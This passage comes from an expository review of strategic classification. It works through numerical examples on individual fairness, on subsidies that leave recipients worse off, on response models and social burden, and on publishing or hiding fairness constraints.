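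Fairness between individuals is even harder to achieve. With a threshold of 1.5 and a cost of 1 per point, someone who starts at 0.51 raises their score at a cost of 0.99 and is accepted, while someone who starts at 0.49 is rejected. *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026) shows that fixed thresholds inherently violate the principle that similar people should receive similar decisions, and describes fairness in the costs individuals bear as an open problem.

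### How a subsidy can make everyone who receives it worse off

Hu and colleagues show that when high costs keep qualified people out, subsidizing those costs can backfire if the decision-maker chooses both the subsidy and the threshold to suit itself. In their example, both groups have scores spread evenly from 0 to 1. Members of the advantaged group are qualified if they score at least 0.4, and members of the disadvantaged group if they score at least 0.3, since the same score can reflect more ability in someone who had fewer opportunities. Acceptance is worth 1. Raising a score from x to z costs the advantaged group (8√z + z) − (8√x + x) and the disadvantaged group 12√z − 12√x.

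1. Without a subsidy, the decision-maker sets a threshold of 0.398. This makes no mistakes about the disadvantaged group, but it accepts unqualified members of the advantaged group who start between 0.272 and 0.4.
2. A threshold of 0.546 would keep all of those people out. But it would also reject qualified members of the disadvantaged group who start between 0.3 and 0.43, which is slightly more people, so the decision-maker doesn't raise the threshold.
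3. If the decision-maker pays 44% of the disadvantaged group's costs, a threshold of 0.546 rejects only those who start between 0.3 and 0.348. Mistakes fall from 6.4% of all applicants to 2.4%, and the decision-maker now prefers the higher threshold.
4. The higher threshold costs the disadvantaged group more than the subsidy saves it. A member who starts at 0.35 used to pay 0.47 and now pays 0.99. One who starts at 0.32 used to pay 0.78 and get in, and is now rejected.

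No applicant in either group gains. The advantaged group faces the same higher threshold without a subsidy, and its unqualified members lose the places they used to get.

The theorem proves that such cases exist but not how common they are, and Hu and colleagues give two more. They also propose that the decision-maker avoid the harm by continuing to classify people as it did before the subsidy. *To Give or Not to Give?* (2025) studies subsidies that make recourse cheaper without making manipulation cheaper, where recourse means the steps by which a rejected person can win a better decision. For a given set of options shown to applicants, a larger subsidy leads more people to take them and never raises the social cost.

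### Does harshness count against a response model?

The burden depends on the threshold, and the threshold depends on how the decision-maker thinks people respond. Jagadeesan and colleagues consider a family of response models in which nobody spends more than acceptance is worth. Within that family, the standard model leads to the strictest best threshold. Their proof also assumes that people's responses don't depend on their true label.

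The worked example shows why. People who start below 0.5 are probably unqualified, and none of them can reach 1.5 for less than acceptance is worth. Raising the threshold above 1.5 can therefore only exclude more people who start above 0.5, most of whom are qualified. No matter how people in the family behave, the decision-maker gains nothing by going above 1.5.

Since the burden rises with the threshold, the standard model also leads to the highest burden in the family. If half the people never react, the best threshold is 1.0 and the burden is 0.20. If people respond noisily, with errors of standard deviation 0.2, the best threshold is about 0.9 and the burden is 0.15. Jagadeesan and colleagues conclude, in what they call a moral stance, that a decision-maker should not select the plausible response model that does the most harm to the people being classified.

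A model of how people respond to a threshold isn't false just because it leads to a harsh policy. Suppose everyone does play best responses, but a decision-maker assumes noisy response because it leads to a kinder policy. The decision-maker sets a threshold of 0.9 and forecasts an error of 23.6%. The actual error is 29.7%, and the classifier accepts 58% of unqualified people.

The decision-maker may still prefer a threshold of 0.9 to one of 1.5 because it burdens qualified people much less. But it can make that choice with a correct forecast, by including the burden in what it minimises. If it treats 0.1 of burden as equal to 3.2 percentage points of error, for example, its best threshold under the standard model is 1.25. This approach is close to what Milli and colleagues propose, and it keeps the prediction separate from the decision about whose interests matter.

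The moral stance is more persuasive when the evidence leaves several models open. If half the people never react and the decision-maker wrongly assumes that everyone does, it sets the threshold at 1.5 instead of 1.0. Its error is then 2.9 points higher than necessary and the burden is 0.54 instead of 0.20, so both sides are worse off. If it makes the opposite mistake, its error is 10.2 points higher than necessary, but the burden on qualified people is lower. A decision-maker who is unsure can reasonably consider who each mistake would hurt. This is a reason to be cautious in acting on a model, but it isn't evidence about whether the model is true. Excluding the harshest model also has no natural stopping point, because another model then becomes the harshest. If we keep going, we end up assuming that hardly anybody reacts.

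The standard model also does not always give an upper limit on the best threshold in practice, because the theorem assumes that the costs and the value of acceptance are known. If acceptance is worth 1.2 but the decision-maker believes it is worth 1, the best threshold is 1.7, which is higher than the one the decision-maker would choose. The evidence on behaviour is a stronger argument against the standard model. For example, Kenyan participants who had seen the rule responded in widely varying ways.

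### Publishing or hiding the fairness rule

Disclosure raised the ordinary rule's error in Kenya, which gives decision-makers a motive for secrecy, but secrecy also affects who bears the burden. *Partial Fairness Awareness* (Lv, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), presented at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, examines this for the constraint meant to make a classifier fair between groups. Such constraints include demographic parity, which requires equal acceptance rates, and equalized odds, which requires equal error rates. They often lead to a different threshold for each group.

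If the fairness constraint is public, members of the advantaged group can use it to work out how far to move. Earlier work by Estornell and colleagues found that the gap in acceptance rates can then be larger than with no constraint, which they call fairness reversal. If the constraint is hidden, people aim for the wrong threshold. Suppose the thresholds are 1.4 for the advantaged group and 1.0 for the disadvantaged group, and everyone believes there is a single threshold of 1.2. Members of the advantaged group who move stop at 1.2 and are rejected. Members of the disadvantaged group who move go 0.2 farther than they need to, and those who start just above 0 don't try, although they could have been accepted.

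Lv and colleagues propose publishing a list of possible constraints without revealing which one applies. In their simulations, each person starts out considering every option equally likely, chooses the features with the best expected result, and updates their beliefs after each decision, for up to 40 rounds. They tested this on data about credit cards, incomes and diabetes, with gender as the group, and on artificial data about mobile payments. On all four datasets, partial disclosure led to a smaller gap in acceptance rates than full disclosure did. It also accepted more qualified people than secrecy did, and often at least as many as full disclosure.

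There is little reason to expect this advantage to last. The paper proves that people's beliefs converge on the true constraint, and people who have worked out the constraint have no reason to behave differently from people who were told it. The paper's test of learning speeds is consistent with this. As people learned between rounds 5 and 40, the gap in acceptance rates between the groups rose from 17.0 to 18.8 percentage points with the slowest learners tested, and from 18.2 to 19.6 with the fastest. The acceptance rate of qualified people also rose, from 54.5% to 57.3% with the slowest learners and from 56.1% to 59.7% with the fastest.

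The main experiments used an even slower learning rate, 0.002. At that rate, 40 rounds would multiply the odds in favour of the true constraint over another by only about 1.2, even if every decision were ten times as likely under the true one. The gap in those experiments may therefore be smaller because people never found out which constraint applied. Real applicants for a loan or a job rarely apply 40 times, so they might not find out either, but they would also suffer the consequences of their early mistakes.

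*Ambiguous Strategic Classification* considers a decision-maker who chooses one classifier but publishes a set of possible ones that includes it. For example, a firm might announce that its coding interview will test either problem-solving or algorithms, so cautious applicants prepare for both. If the chosen classifier stays the same, adding others to the set cannot lower the burden, because a cautious applicant has to satisfy all of them. The burden can fall if the firm also changes its classifier to suit the set.

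Under this kind of uncertainty, the social burden can be very different from what people spend. Suppose the threshold in the worked example is 0.5, and the decision-maker reveals only that it lies between 0.5 and 3. A cautious person who starts below 2 would have to spend more than 1 to be sure of acceptance, so they stay where they are. Almost nobody spends anything, and the error is 15.9%. The social burden is still about 2.0, because it counts what people would have to spend to be certain of acceptance. A regulator who looked only at the burden would reject this arrangement, while one who looked only at spending and accuracy would approve it even though applicants would not know the actual threshold.
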